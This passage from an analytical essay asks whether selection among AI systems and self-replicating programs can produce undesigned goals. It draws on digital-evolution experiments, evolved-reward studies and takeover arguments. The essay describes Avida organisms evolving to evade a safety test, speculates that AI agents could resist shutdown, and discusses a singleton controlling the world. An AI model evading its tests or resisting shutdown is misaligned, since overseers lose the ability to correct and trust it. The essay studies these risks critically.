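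That condition excludes competitors, so the argument shows how a winner could stay in power but not whether anyone will win. The argument also requires people, or whoever founds the institution, to build AI systems that faithfully hold the chosen values. Holden Karnofsky has argued that lock-in is possible, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he lists it among the weakest parts of his own case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

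In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias post about the philosopher William MacAskill's work, the economist Robin Hanson argues that values could stop changing without a single power controlling the world. An immortal power with stable values might take over and forbid deviations, or decentralised competition in a stable world might continue until the fittest values were the most common. Selection would produce the second outcome, but the first would preserve whatever values the winner happened to have.

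### Competition at an expanding frontier

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) also described how competition could escape central control. He imagined a wave of colonists spreading from Earth for a million years. They travel as "seeds", which could be as small as a grain of pollen and might carry a single mind or the information to build trillions. A seed lands at an "oasis" such as a star or comet, uses the resources there to grow, and sends out more seeds.

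While the region near Earth is growing and innovating quickly, a central power can deal with rebels by sending richer and more advanced forces after them. Once technology stops improving, pursuers lose that advantage, and ships that travel no faster than the colonists never catch up with them. Even a reply sent at the speed of light can take centuries. If the colonists at the front move at half the speed of light and one group breaks the rules 100 light-years from Earth, the news takes 100 years to reach Earth and the reply takes another 300 years to catch up with the group, a total delay of 400 years. If the colonists move at nine-tenths of the speed of light, the total delay is 2,000 years.

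After that, threats and rewards from the centre would have little effect at the front. Colonists who expanded faster would claim the next oases, and their descendants would tend to inherit the same strategy. After many rounds, nearly all colonists at the front would descend from those who had used close to the fastest strategy. They would use up each oasis without regard for what they left behind, and devote few resources to anything that did not speed up expansion.

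This conclusion assumes that colonists start out with enough variety, pass on their tendencies reliably and compete for many generations. It also assumes that travel is difficult enough to require frequent stops, and that conquering an occupied oasis takes more resources than it yields. Hanson estimated "at least a 5 percent chance" that all these assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years, which is modest support for a prediction about AI.

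Even in this scenario, selection determines less than it first seems to. The race at the front only weakly discourages colonists from leaving a few members behind. Those who stay can fill the settled region and defend it indefinitely, so what the region is like long after the front has passed depends mainly on who stayed and what they wanted. Hanson describes their strategies as "somewhat arbitrary" because they persist despite selection. Most of the inhabited galaxy might therefore reflect accidents of its settlement, although local selection could eventually change that.

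The frontier argument also has an exception that involves exact copying. In Hanson's account, central control could last if every colonist had nearly the same personality and worked to prevent deviations in neighbours, descendants and future selves. A singleton could try to arrange this by putting a copy of itself in every seed, so that no orders had to travel from Earth. It would have to do so before any varied colonists escaped. The copies would also have to adapt to unfamiliar places for a million years without changing their goals, which is much harder than copying a file without errors.

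### Selection on every stored part

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen argue that even a singleton, a single AI system that controlled the world, could not stop evolution. In their view, such a system would still contain a population, because it would consist of a vast number of chips, programs, sensors, power stations and factories that would wear out and need replacing.

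"Code" here means any stable arrangement that has effects, such as the physical structure of a chip or the software running on it. These effects can change how long the code lasts and how often it gets reproduced. A chip design that leads factories to make more chips of the same design will become more common, whether or not anyone intended this. Selection acts on every such effect, including those the system's designers never thought to measure.

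A system that learns also keeps creating new code, so it never runs out of variation. Landry and Ellen expect the process to be fast, because machines can send software across the planet in seconds and produce new hardware in days. Over time, they argue, the parts that persist will be those whose effects maintain the conditions that machines need. They call this "substrate-needs convergence". Making chips involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill people, and machines do not need breathable air or farmland, so they expect that this convergence would eventually make the planet uninhabitable for people if AI became fully autonomous.

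One reply is that the system could notice harmful changes and reverse them. Landry and Ellen answer that it would have to detect, predict and evaluate how all its parts affect each other and the outside world. They argue that these effects are too numerous for any control system to track, especially since the control system's own parts also change. Some harmful variants would therefore escape correction, and selection would keep favouring them.

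Their argument makes a good case that selection would persist. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero only if a trait has no association with how many copies its carriers leave. Among billions of parts, that would almost never be exactly true. But this shows very little about how strong selection would be. The human body never completely stops competition among its own cells, and tumours kill many people. Yet most bodies control that competition for decades, and it does not determine what a person wants.

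The effect of selection depends on the size of the advantage, the length of a generation and the rate of correction. Suppose a chip design has a side effect that gives it 0.1% more successors than its rivals, and a new generation of hardware arrives every two years. The design would take about 9,200 generations, or more than 18,000 years, to spread from 1 chip in 10,000 to half of them. A controller that corrected 1 copy in 1,000 would stop the design from spreading. With a 10% advantage, the design would take less than 200 years, and the controller would need to correct about 1 copy in 11 to stop it. Landry and Ellen have not shown which of these cases is closer to the truth.

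A controller also doesn't have to understand a change to correct it. It can compare a program with a stored reference copy and restore the original whenever they differ, without predicting what the difference would do in the world. This works for a system that keeps its parts the same, but not for one that keeps learning and redesigning itself, because a newly invented part has no reference copy. Landry and Ellen's argument is therefore much stronger against a system that continues to innovate than against one that has stopped.

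Imperfect correction would also favour variants that escape detection, as Müller and colleagues warn. But Landry and Ellen would need to prove two things to show that these variants would inevitably take over: that such variants must arise, and that they would multiply faster than an improving controller could find new ways to detect them. A general limit on prediction is not enough to prove either.

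The direction of selection is uncertain as well. At present, people make more hardware when they want more of it, so effects that please customers are among those that most help a chip design spread. Selection would favour conditions that harm people only if machines could maintain and reproduce themselves without human help. Landry and Ellen assume this full autonomy, and the transition to it would depend partly on the goals that AI systems had already learned.

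### Telling selected goals from learned ones

Researchers could separate selection from learning by running the same lineages with and without selection. Suppose they start 20 populations from copies of one model. In ten of them, the models that score best on a useful task become the parents of the next generation. In the other ten, the researchers pick the parents at random. Every population gets the same training between generations. The researchers also test every model for a goal such as staying in operation, but they don't use the results to choose parents.

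If training or reasoning produces the goal, it should become equally common in the scored and lottery populations. If selection produces it, it should become more common in the scored populations and show no consistent trend in the lottery ones. A goal that appears in both but ends up more common in the scored populations has both causes, and the difference in frequency measures how much selection added.

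The researchers could then look for the source of the learned part. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR recommends ablation tests, in which investigators remove particular training data and see whether the behaviour changes. In the 20 populations, the researchers might remove every training example in which a system benefits from avoiding shutdown. If the goal then vanished from the lottery populations but kept becoming more common in the scored ones, selection would be spreading it without those examples.

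## What evolved in simulated populations of programs

Selection is easiest to separate from learning in a population whose members can't learn. Since about 1990, researchers have built computer worlds in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space or running time. Most of these programs get no training and are too simple to reason, so a new trait can spread among them only through selection or chance.

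### Living off other programs

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer with room in its memory for 60,000 instructions. He started it with one hand-written, 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Copying sometimes went wrong, which produced mutants, and Tierra made room for new programs by deleting the oldest ones and those that caused the most errors. Ray set no other standard of success, because he thought evolution would be more creative if programs were free to find their own ways of leaving copies.

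Thomas Ray, who created Tierra, expected to spend years adjusting it before anything interesting happened. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, reports that a complex ecology appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

Some of the programs that evolved in Tierra were parasites. A program could write only to its own block of memory, but it could run its neighbours' code. Each jump in the code specified a short pattern instead of a fixed address, and the machine searched outwards in both directions for the nearest match. A mutant that had lost its copying code could therefore jump to a neighbour's copying code and run that. The best-known parasite had only 45 instructions, so it took much less time to copy than the 80-instruction ancestor.

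Some programs then evolved patterns that the parasites' jumps didn't match. Others, called hyper-parasites, copied themselves with processor time taken from any parasite that used them. Later, social programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, along with cheaters that got copied by inserting themselves between a group's members.

Ray created the kind of jump that made parasitism possible, but he didn't design parasitism or reward it. There is little reason to call it a goal, though, because a parasite has only one way to get itself copied. If it has no suitable neighbour within range, the machine ignores the jump and moves on to the next instruction.

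### Building a complex function

Avida, a successor to Tierra, also starts with a hand-written program that can copy itself. Its users call the programs organisms, and Avida gives extra running time to those that perform logical operations on numbers. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how complicated abilities evolve. The hardest operation they rewarded was EQU, which checks whether two 32-bit numbers are equal.

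EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Each of the 23 evolved a different version, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful. Lehman and colleagues report that in two cases a mutation halved fitness but made it possible for a later one to complete the function.

The researchers also ran 50 populations in which they rewarded only EQU, and none of these populations evolved it. No particular simpler operation was essential, but selection had to favour some of them so that EQU could evolve from them.

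The researchers rewarded EQU on purpose, so it isn't an example of an undesigned goal, but the control experiment is relevant to how one might evolve. Resisting shutdown by whatever means are available would require several abilities, such as recognising a threat and planning a response. Blind selection would be unlikely to produce the combination if each ability were useless on its own. In commercial AI systems, however, each one is already useful and developers train for it, so the missing step may be much smaller than it was for an Avida organism.

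### Passing a test by playing dead

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, once tried to prevent organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise.

Ofria found that he had used the same inputs in every test. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to reproduce at all. He changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment, but copying rates still rose. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that earned them extra running time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test. If five such mutants arose, the chance that at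 least one would pass was about 97%. The descendants of a mutant that passed faced no further test until they mutated again.

He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

This is direct evidence for Müller and colleagues' claim that imperfect control selects for evasion, and it came from programs that couldn't have understood what a test was. It also supports Boudry's view that breeders can correct their mistakes. However, an AI system's willingness to deceive is harder to measure than a copying rate or the deaths of Muir's hens.

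Nobody designed the organisms to play dead, but the first version of this behavior looks like a habit rather than a goal because it depended on particular inputs. After Ofria blocked it, new mutations gave the population a second way to evade the test, but there is no sign that any single organism switched from one method to the other.

A trait that lowers fitness can also survive because removing it would damage something else. In Aevol, another simulation in the collection, organisms could secrete a substance that helped their neighbours. Researchers kept the fitness penalty for secretion low until it evolved, then raised the penalty. Most populations soon stopped secreting, but some kept doing so even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times. In those populations, the genes for secretion often overlapped with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation that disabled one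 was likely to disable the other. Secretion in these populations is an extreme case of a correlated trait, and a breeder would have found it very hard to remove.

### Self-copying from random code

Ray and the developers of Avida supplied the first self-copying program. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether one would arise without being supplied. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In their programming language, only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and two of those copy a byte from one place to another.

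In each round, or epoch, the simulation paired strings at random, joined each pair into one program, ran it, and split the result back into two strings. It had no scoring system. It also never added or removed strings, so a string could spread only by overwriting others.

Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. The proportion was about the same when the researchers turned off random mutation, because the strings still rewrote themselves and each other. In runs of 128 epochs, self-copiers took over just 3 times in 1,000, so they were rarely there from the start. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arose mainly through interaction and self-modification.

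Members of the same Google team have since revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests individual strings for self-copying, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. They then compared the soup with simply generating random strings:

| Method | Average number of strings tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---:|
| Interacting strings | 5,000,000 |
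| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, about half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful byte value made more common | 94,000 |

The two fastest methods use the researchers' knowledge of the language, so the comparison slightly favors them over the soup. Even so, it shows that interaction was not an especially effective way to find self-copiers. Interaction was necessary for them to spread, though. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that combined previously copied pieces into more complex strings, self-copiers still appeared but didn't take over.

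Even in an ordinary soup, a self-copier doesn't always spread. When the 2024 team put a working self-copier into a fresh soup, self-copiers took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. In the other runs, it presumably disappeared early, often because another string overwrote it.

Self-copying didn't arise in every language the team tried. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, and its shortest known self-copier is 60 bytes long. The team also designed a variant in which 25 bytes are enough. Neither language produced a self-copier in billions of executions, although one that the team inserted by hand often took over. If only one arrangement of 25 bytes worked, a random string of that length would match it about once in 10^60 attempts. Many arrangements may work, but evidently too few for one to appear in these runs.

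Nobody wrote the self-copying programs that took over the soup or rewarded them for copying, so their copying is perhaps the clearest undesigned trait in any of these experiments. The program the team analysed runs a short loop that copies one byte at a time, whatever the neighbouring string contains. This behaviour is useful to the program but has very little in common with a goal.

### Mutations from a language model

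Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors try to crash each other inside a shared memory. Ray thought such programs were unlikely to evolve, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. He gave Tierra a language of only 32 instructions to reduce this problem. By his count, a comparable language for Core War had about 100 billion instructions, once he included the numbers attached to each one. Later researchers evolved warriors through random changes, but mostly in small versions of the game.

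A language model can propose changes that are more likely to work. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) started with one warrior and asked GPT-4.1 mini to improve its code. In each round they searched for a new champion that did well in a battle against all the previous ones. The warriors still running at each moment shared a fixed amount of credit, so a warrior scored more by surviving longer and by eliminating rivals. Each warrior inherited its source code. The 96 main runs appear to have lasted 20 rounds each.

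Warriors the model wrote without selection beat an average of 1.7% of human-written warriors. Those evolved against a single opponent beat or tied 27.9%. Over successive rounds, champions became better at fighting human-written warriors they had never faced. One of the strongest beat about 80% of its human-written opponents. Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, even though their code remained just as varied.

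The researchers hadn't selected for that similarity, so it was undesigned. The best warriors also tended to run many threads at once, which makes them hard to kill because an opponent has to stop every thread. The scoring rule was designed to reward survival, so this apparent self-preservation is unsurprising. AI agents scored on how long they stay in operation could become hard to switch off for the same reason.

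### Survival as the only requirement

Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, removed the score. They put small neural networks in a row of cells and gave each one a game or a simulated robot to control. At every time step, a network had some chance of copying itself, with small random changes to its weights, into a neighbouring cell if that cell was empty. A network died when it met a condition the researchers had chosen, such as letting a pole fall over. Networks that lived longer therefore tended to leave more copies.

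The pole-balancing experiment took about a minute. The first 200 networks survived for around 100 time steps on average. After about 300 networks, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled every cell.

Other networks evolved stranger ways to survive. In a version of Pong where losing a point meant death, a network found a paddle position that made the computer opponent always return the ball to the same place, so the rally never ended. In Space Invaders, destroying the last alien ended the game, which also meant death, so the networks evolved to shoot every alien except one and then dodge its fire.

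Schmidgall and Hays chose the conditions for death, so they were partly acting as breeders. When they required the Pong players to score points regularly to stay alive, endless rallies no longer kept players alive, and the population evolved to score. But they did not design players to spare the last alien, since they would have expected a good player to destroy them all.

Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026), in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, selected for even less. Each cell of their 200 × 200 grid could hold a tiny neural network with 44 adjustable numbers. An empty cell next to a living one could receive a mutated copy of its neighbour's network, and a network died if its output was too low. They tested 24 combinations of settings, running each one five times for 1,000 generations. In 20 of the 24, some cells survived to the end in all five runs. The other four all had a lifespan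 of only four generations and frequent replacement of the networks in living cells.

These populations kept producing new networks, and some types spread while others went extinct. But the researchers call this drift rather than adaptation, because no network that met the minimum for survival was better than another. Persistent copying with mutation is therefore not enough to produce interesting behaviour, let alone a drive. The networks also have to face a problem that some solve better than others.

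### Why the novelty runs out

Researchers call a system open-ended if it keeps producing novelty without a fixed objective. Life on Earth has done so for billions of years, but simulated populations often slow down or settle into a few forms.

Success can stop the turnover that evolution depends on. After a network in the pole-balancing experiment became immortal, every cell was soon full and nothing died, so there was no room for new variants. Similarly, when Jain and colleagues removed the limit on lifespan, the grid filled up, few cells died, and the number of distinct networks rose and then fell.

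Selection can also favour programs that copy themselves with fewer changes. Researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rates, expecting better results, but the organisms evolved to stop mutating entirely. If mutations break 20% of a program's copies and improve 1 in 1,000, a rival that copies itself exactly leaves 25% more working copies in every generation, which easily outweighs the rare improvement. Evolving programs have also accumulated junk code, which makes a random change less likely to hit anything important. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that an intelligent system might copy itself exactly to preserve its goals, but selection can produce the same behaviour in programs that have no goals.

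A third reason is that the simulated world may run out of new problems. Avida offered no reward for anything harder than EQU. In Digital Red Queen the opponents kept changing, but by the twentieth round the newest champion was only one of 20, so each new round changed the task less than the one before. Kumar and colleagues say this partly explains why the warriors' behaviour changed more and more slowly.

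Ongoing changes in code can hide a lack of new behaviour. At high mutation rates, the cellular automata contained many different networks, but nearly all living cells ended up in the same visible state. An auditor who counted distinct sets of weights would have thought the population was becoming more diverse.

AI systems that compete in the real world would have more room than any of these programs and would face more varied problems, because people, laws and rival systems all change. They could also get new variants from a language model, as the Core War experiment did. So the stalling of small simulations is weak evidence that evolution among AI systems would stall too, though it does show that replication, mutation and competition don't guarantee endless innovation.

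### Whether any of these traits is a goal

Parasitism, playing dead, self-copying and sparing the last alien all spread without anyone specifying or choosing them. None of these behaviors clearly meets the test for a goal, which is finding different ways to reach the same outcome.

Some of the populations seem to pass that test. When Ofria blocked one way of evading his test, the Avida population evolved another. But a population will do this whenever variants that survive the new conditions leave more copies, as the resistant variant of Spiegelman's RNA did. An operator who keeps closing loopholes may find such a population as hard to control as a single cunning opponent, but its persistence comes from selection and would stop if copying stopped.

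The Space Invaders player is the best candidate for a goal in an individual. It dodged shots from different positions, so it varied its movements to reach the same outcome. However, it could have done this with a fixed set of reactions to the game's memory, which was all it could observe. A test could add a new danger, such as a wall that closes in from one side, and make its position visible in that memory. A player that had only evolved reactions to alien fire would probably let the wall crush it. If players moved away the first time they met the wall, and also avoided other unfamiliar dangers, the case for a goal of staying alive would be much stronger. This would be surprising in a network with only 32 hidden units and no way to adjust its weights during its life.

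## Whether selection produces goals or only behaviour

The programs that evolved in simulations mostly had habits rather than goals, partly because few of them could learn. A program with fixed reactions can only repeat what helped its ancestors. An agent that learns during its life can find new ways to get something, but it needs an internal standard for telling better results from worse ones. If the agent inherits that standard, selection can change it, which is the most direct way selection could give an AI system a goal.

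### When learning beats a habit

Suppose agents start life in different places, each with food on either the left or the right. An agent that inherits a habit of going left gets 10 meals if the food is on the left and none otherwise. An agent that learns where the food is loses some time trying both sides, but gets 8 meals either way. If the food is on the left in a fraction p of places, the habit yields 10p meals on average, so selection favours learning over the habit only when p is below 0.8.

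The same reasoning applies to change over time. *Evolutionary Consequences of Learning Strategies in a Dynamic Rugged Landscape* (Le, O'Neill and Brabazon, 2019) notes that learning can matter more when the environment changes too fast for evolution to encode enough information for a species to survive.

The learner also has to treat a meal as a success. It can't learn from its number of offspring, because that total comes too late. *Learning and evolution* explains that an individual's senses give it a great deal of information throughout its life, but only very indirect information about how well it is doing. Evolution may be able to turn some of this information into an internal reward. An agent that inherited a reward for sitting in the shade would learn to find shade as efficiently as others learned to find food, but it would starve, and its reward would disappear with it.

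### Inherited goals in a simulated world

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) tested whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback. Their agents lived in a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent had two small neural networks. Learning adjusted the action network, which turned what the agent sensed into a movement. The evaluation network turned the same information into one number for how good the situation was. The agent inherited this network, and learning never changed it.

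Learning made a move more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rose after it, and less likely if the evaluation fell. In a 2026 reconstruction of this world, a plant two cells away produces an input of 0.83 and an adjacent plant produces an input of 1. An agent that inherits a positive weight on that input therefore rates a step towards the plant as an improvement, while one that inherits a negative weight learns by the same method to avoid food. Agents with the negative weight tend to die before they reproduce, so nobody has to specify which weight is right.

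Ackley and Littman found that populations with both evolution and learning were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one of them. They reported no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt their simulated world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and ran each kind of population 4,000 times. They also tested agents that used short lists of adjustable rules instead of neural networks. The table gives the average number of steps before a population died out, with runs stopped at 2,000.

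| | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Learning and inheritance** | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| **Learning only** | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| **Inheritance only** | 837 | 1,013 |

Inheritance added 61 steps for neural networks that learned and 128 for rule lists that learned. These gains are modest, and some of them may have come from inheriting a better action network rather than a better evaluation. Inheritance without learning did not help the neural networks, since agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps. The runs were also short, which gave selection little time to work.

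Ackley and Littman followed one successful population for much longer, over millions of steps, and saw two further effects. The first is the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that agents once had to learn, such as approaching plants, gradually becomes innate. The second, which they called shielding, occurs when a good inborn action network protects a bad evaluation network from selection. If agents approach plants from birth, an inherited dislike of plants does less damage, so selection does less to remove it.

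These effects make evolved goals less durable than they first appear. Selection may produce a goal while the agents need to learn, replace it with a habit once the environment is stable, and then let the unused goal drift. If the environment later changes and learning matters again, the population might start pursuing a goal that never helped its ancestors.

### Rewards that differ from success

It would be natural to expect selection to produce a reward for whatever counts as success. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that a different reward can work better. They defined the best reward function for an agent as

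r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where r is a candidate reward function, h is the life history of an agent that learns from r, and F measures how successful that life was. E averages over the environments in which the agent might find itself. The agent learns only from r, and F determines which r wins.

In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 cells. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied between environments. Eating kept the agent from being hungry for one step, and its score was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to the score directly, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after each drink it had a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again.

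Singh and his co-authors tested 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave these rewards at each step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward for relieving thirst helped because an agent that had never eaten while free of thirst could still learn that going to the water was an improvement. The agent counted each future reward 1% less for every step it had to wait, so a constant reward of r per step had a long-run value of r/0.01, or 100r. Remaining hungry and thirsty therefore had a value of −5, and staying beside the water had a value of about −1.

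Now suppose the agent walks back and forth between water and food. Say a round trip takes 20 steps, the agent is free of hunger on 2 of them, and it is thirsty on half of the other 18. Its total reward for the trip is 2 × 0.5 − 9 × 0.05 − 9 × 0.01 = 0.46, or 0.023 per step, so this behaviour is worth about 2.3. The agent does best by eating, but the smaller reward for not being thirsty helps it learn to do so. If only eating brought a reward, staying thirsty and staying by the water would both be worth zero, and the agent would have no reason to drink until it discovered that drinking led to food.

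If the reward for drinking were too large, the agent would eat too little. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty earned 0.1 per step, staying by the water would be worth 10 and the round trip only about 7, so the agent would eat less the better it learned. Singh and colleagues found reward functions with a similar effect, which left agents thirsty much less often but stopped them from eating enough. Every function that beat the best one based on hunger alone penalised thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04.

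Their second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was inside two boxes, and an agent had to open a closed box and eat at once before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half-open. Agents therefore learned to open boxes long before there was any food in them, and were ready when it appeared.

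These agents come closer to having undesigned goals than anything in Tierra or Avida. The researchers wanted agents that ate, and in an automated search, agents did better at this when they were also made to seek water or open boxes. Each agent had to learn a route that suited its own environment, so different agents reached the same outcome by different means. However, Singh and his colleagues found these rewards by testing every candidate on a list, not by having a population compete. They also decided that a reward could depend on thirst or on the state of the boxes. An evolving population would have to find a useful reward through small inherited changes, and might get stuck on a worse one.

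The best reward can differ from success because agents are limited. An agent that could work out the best behaviour immediately would need no reward for drinking, since it would see that water made eating possible. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) develops this point for designers, who can sometimes improve an agent's performance by giving it goals that differ from their own. More capable agents might therefore need fewer of these built-in substitutes. They could instead reason that water or computing time was useful, as in instrumental convergence, and stop pursuing it when it wasn't. An agent with an evolved drive would go on finding the substitute rewarding after it had stopped being useful.

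### An internal estimate of fitness

van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents*, argues that evolution gives organisms a more general goal. He thinks each organism produces an internal estimate of its own fitness, here meaning its expected rate of reproduction. The estimate isn't a number stored in one place. It is spread through the organism's physiology and built from rough indicators such as hunger and danger, some of which may be wrong.

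In his theory, the organism changes itself at random, and the variance of these changes is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the estimate. An organism that estimates 2 offspring per unit of time would have a quarter of the variance of one that estimates 0.5. It therefore changes less when things are going well and more when they are going badly. The larger changes often make matters worse but sometimes improve them. Random change can succeed on average because the few lucky variants multiply exponentially. Some bacteria find food in a similar way, by swimming straight while conditions improve and changing direction at random more often when they don't.

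van Hateren considers a high estimate to be the organism's ultimate goal, and everything else it pursues to be a sub-goal. If breeding robots for speed gave way to free reproduction, a lineage could abandon speed as soon as something else helped it reproduce more. He also warns that a goal assigned by people would be unstable in self-reproducing machines. The part of the machine that held the goal could change along with the rest, and variants whose goals happened to favour reproduction would leave more descendants. In his view the assigned goal would turn into a goal of reproducing, "gradually, but inevitably", and faster in more intelligent agents because they change their sub-goals more readily.

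"Inevitably" is too strong, because the drift requires changes to the goal that descendants inherit and that improve reproduction. Neither condition holds if developers copy the original goal exactly and choose which machines to reproduce by how well they pursue it. Developers could also stop variants that value reproduction from spreading by restoring the assigned goal in enough copies. Van Hateren mentions animal husbandry as proof that people can control reproduction, but expects agents capable of symbolic reasoning to resist. That expectation assumes these agents already have goals that control would frustrate. The simulations he cites test whether an internal estimate can help a population evolve, not whether a language model would lose a goal that its developers gave it.

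His account also differs from the hunger and thirst experiments in what selection puts inside the agent. The thirsty agents had no estimate of their overall success. They had a reward for one useful condition, which is enough for selection to produce a drive. An AI system could therefore acquire a drive to gather computing time without a goal of reproducing, even if that behaviour had spread because it led to more copies.

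### New strategies under a fixed reward

Competition can produce surprising behaviour without changing any reward. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The seekers couldn't move at the start, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

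The hiders learned to block doorways with boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, so the hiders began locking the ramps in place before the seekers could use them. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the room to look into a shelter, which the researchers hadn't expected the simulated physics to allow. The hiders learned to lock the boxes too. The researchers gave no reward for handling any of these objects, so competition between the teams was enough to produce a long series of new strategies.

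The hide-and-seek agents competed but didn't undergo selection in the sense used here, because they improved through reinforcement learning and didn't leave unequal numbers of descendants. Their reward also stayed the same throughout. The trained hiders' behaviour could be explained equally well by a drive to collect boxes or a goal of staying hidden. Removing the seekers could distinguish the two, provided the hiders could tell that nobody was looking for them. If they kept building shelters, they would have either a habit or a new goal of having a shelter, and changing the available materials would help show which.

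Similarly, a trading agent that invents a new form of fraud in a competitive market may only have found a better way to earn profit, which was already its goal. The fraud could be just as harmful as one driven by a new goal, but the remedy would be to change what developers reward rather than to look for an evolved drive.

### Rewards that change during use

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) let the rewards themselves change. He simulated creatures in a small ecosystem where no fixed reward would suit every situation, and his algorithm updated each creature's reward function through learning and expectation. Without outside intervention, the creatures stopped doing something that had initially been rewarding but eventually harmed them, did more of what helped, and responded suitably to new kinds of object. Bailey designed the updating rule but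 not the particular rewards that resulted. Because the rewards changed during continuous learning, the study is better evidence that a learning system can revise its own goals than that selection among systems can change them.

Language models have already helped evolve rewards, but for other agents. In *Eureka* (2023), Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. They trained robots with each one, gave GPT-4 the results and asked it to improve the best function. The final reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks. People still defined success on each task, so this was a breeder scenario in which selection acted on rewards.

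A language model can also provide its own rewards. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta had a model generate answers, score them, and train on its own preferences, then repeated the process with the improved model. Training changed the model's judgement, which was the source of its rewards. But the researchers wrote the scoring instructions, and no population of models competed. Goals could drift this way within a lineage, though the experiment does not show that selection would favour a particular drift.

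Selection on internal rewards could also make agents more cooperative. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, by Wang, Hughes and colleagues, studies this in problems where individual incentives conflict with the common good. What evolves would probably depend on whether developers judged agents by individual or group success, as it did with Muir's hens.

### The human comparison

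Humans are the best-known example of selection producing goals that differ from what it selected for. In the past, people who enjoyed sex and sweet food tended to have more children, so those desires became common. People now have sex with contraception and eat far more sugar than is good for them, pursuing the same pleasures even when they no longer lead to reproduction.

Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) identified the same possible conflict in simulated agents. Reinforcement learning can weaken an agent's preference for any action, including mating, so an agent could learn not to reproduce. This would be sensible if mating used energy and the agent's reward depended only on its energy.

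Writers on AI safety often argue that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, yet humans don't try to maximise it, so an AI system that people optimise for human values may not end up pursuing those values either. The Alignment Forum post *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* calls the first premise technically incorrect shorthand and the second at least misleading. It suggests that the human case may be weak evidence that AI systems would go on pursuing human values.

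The objection to the first premise fits the mathematics of selection, which doesn't require fitness to be any organism's goal. Selection favoured hunger, lust and affection for children because they raised fitness. Many of those drives still work much as they did, and most parents still care for their children in cities very unlike the places where that care evolved. Whether humans are an example of failure therefore depends on whether one compares their goals with fitness itself or with the traits that selection favoured.

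A separate objection is that AI training differs too much from evolution for the comparison to tell us much. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that evolution shaped human values only indirectly, through genes that influence how a brain learns. It had no way to check and correct what a person had learned, whereas AI developers can adjust a model's weights directly in response to its behaviour, thousands of times in one training run. Human ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them pursue it. A language model already has concepts of honesty and human welfare, which training could in principle strengthen.

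This is a good reason not to predict the result of training one model from human evolution, but it is a weaker objection when AI systems compete over many generations. Like human evolution, selection among finished systems acts indirectly if it changes training recipes or internal rewards while each system still learns for itself. Dalla Riva's selected models inherited a recipe in this way. The comparison with human evolution therefore fits selection between lineages better than it fits training within a model, though developers could weaken the comparison by inspecting what each generation had learned.

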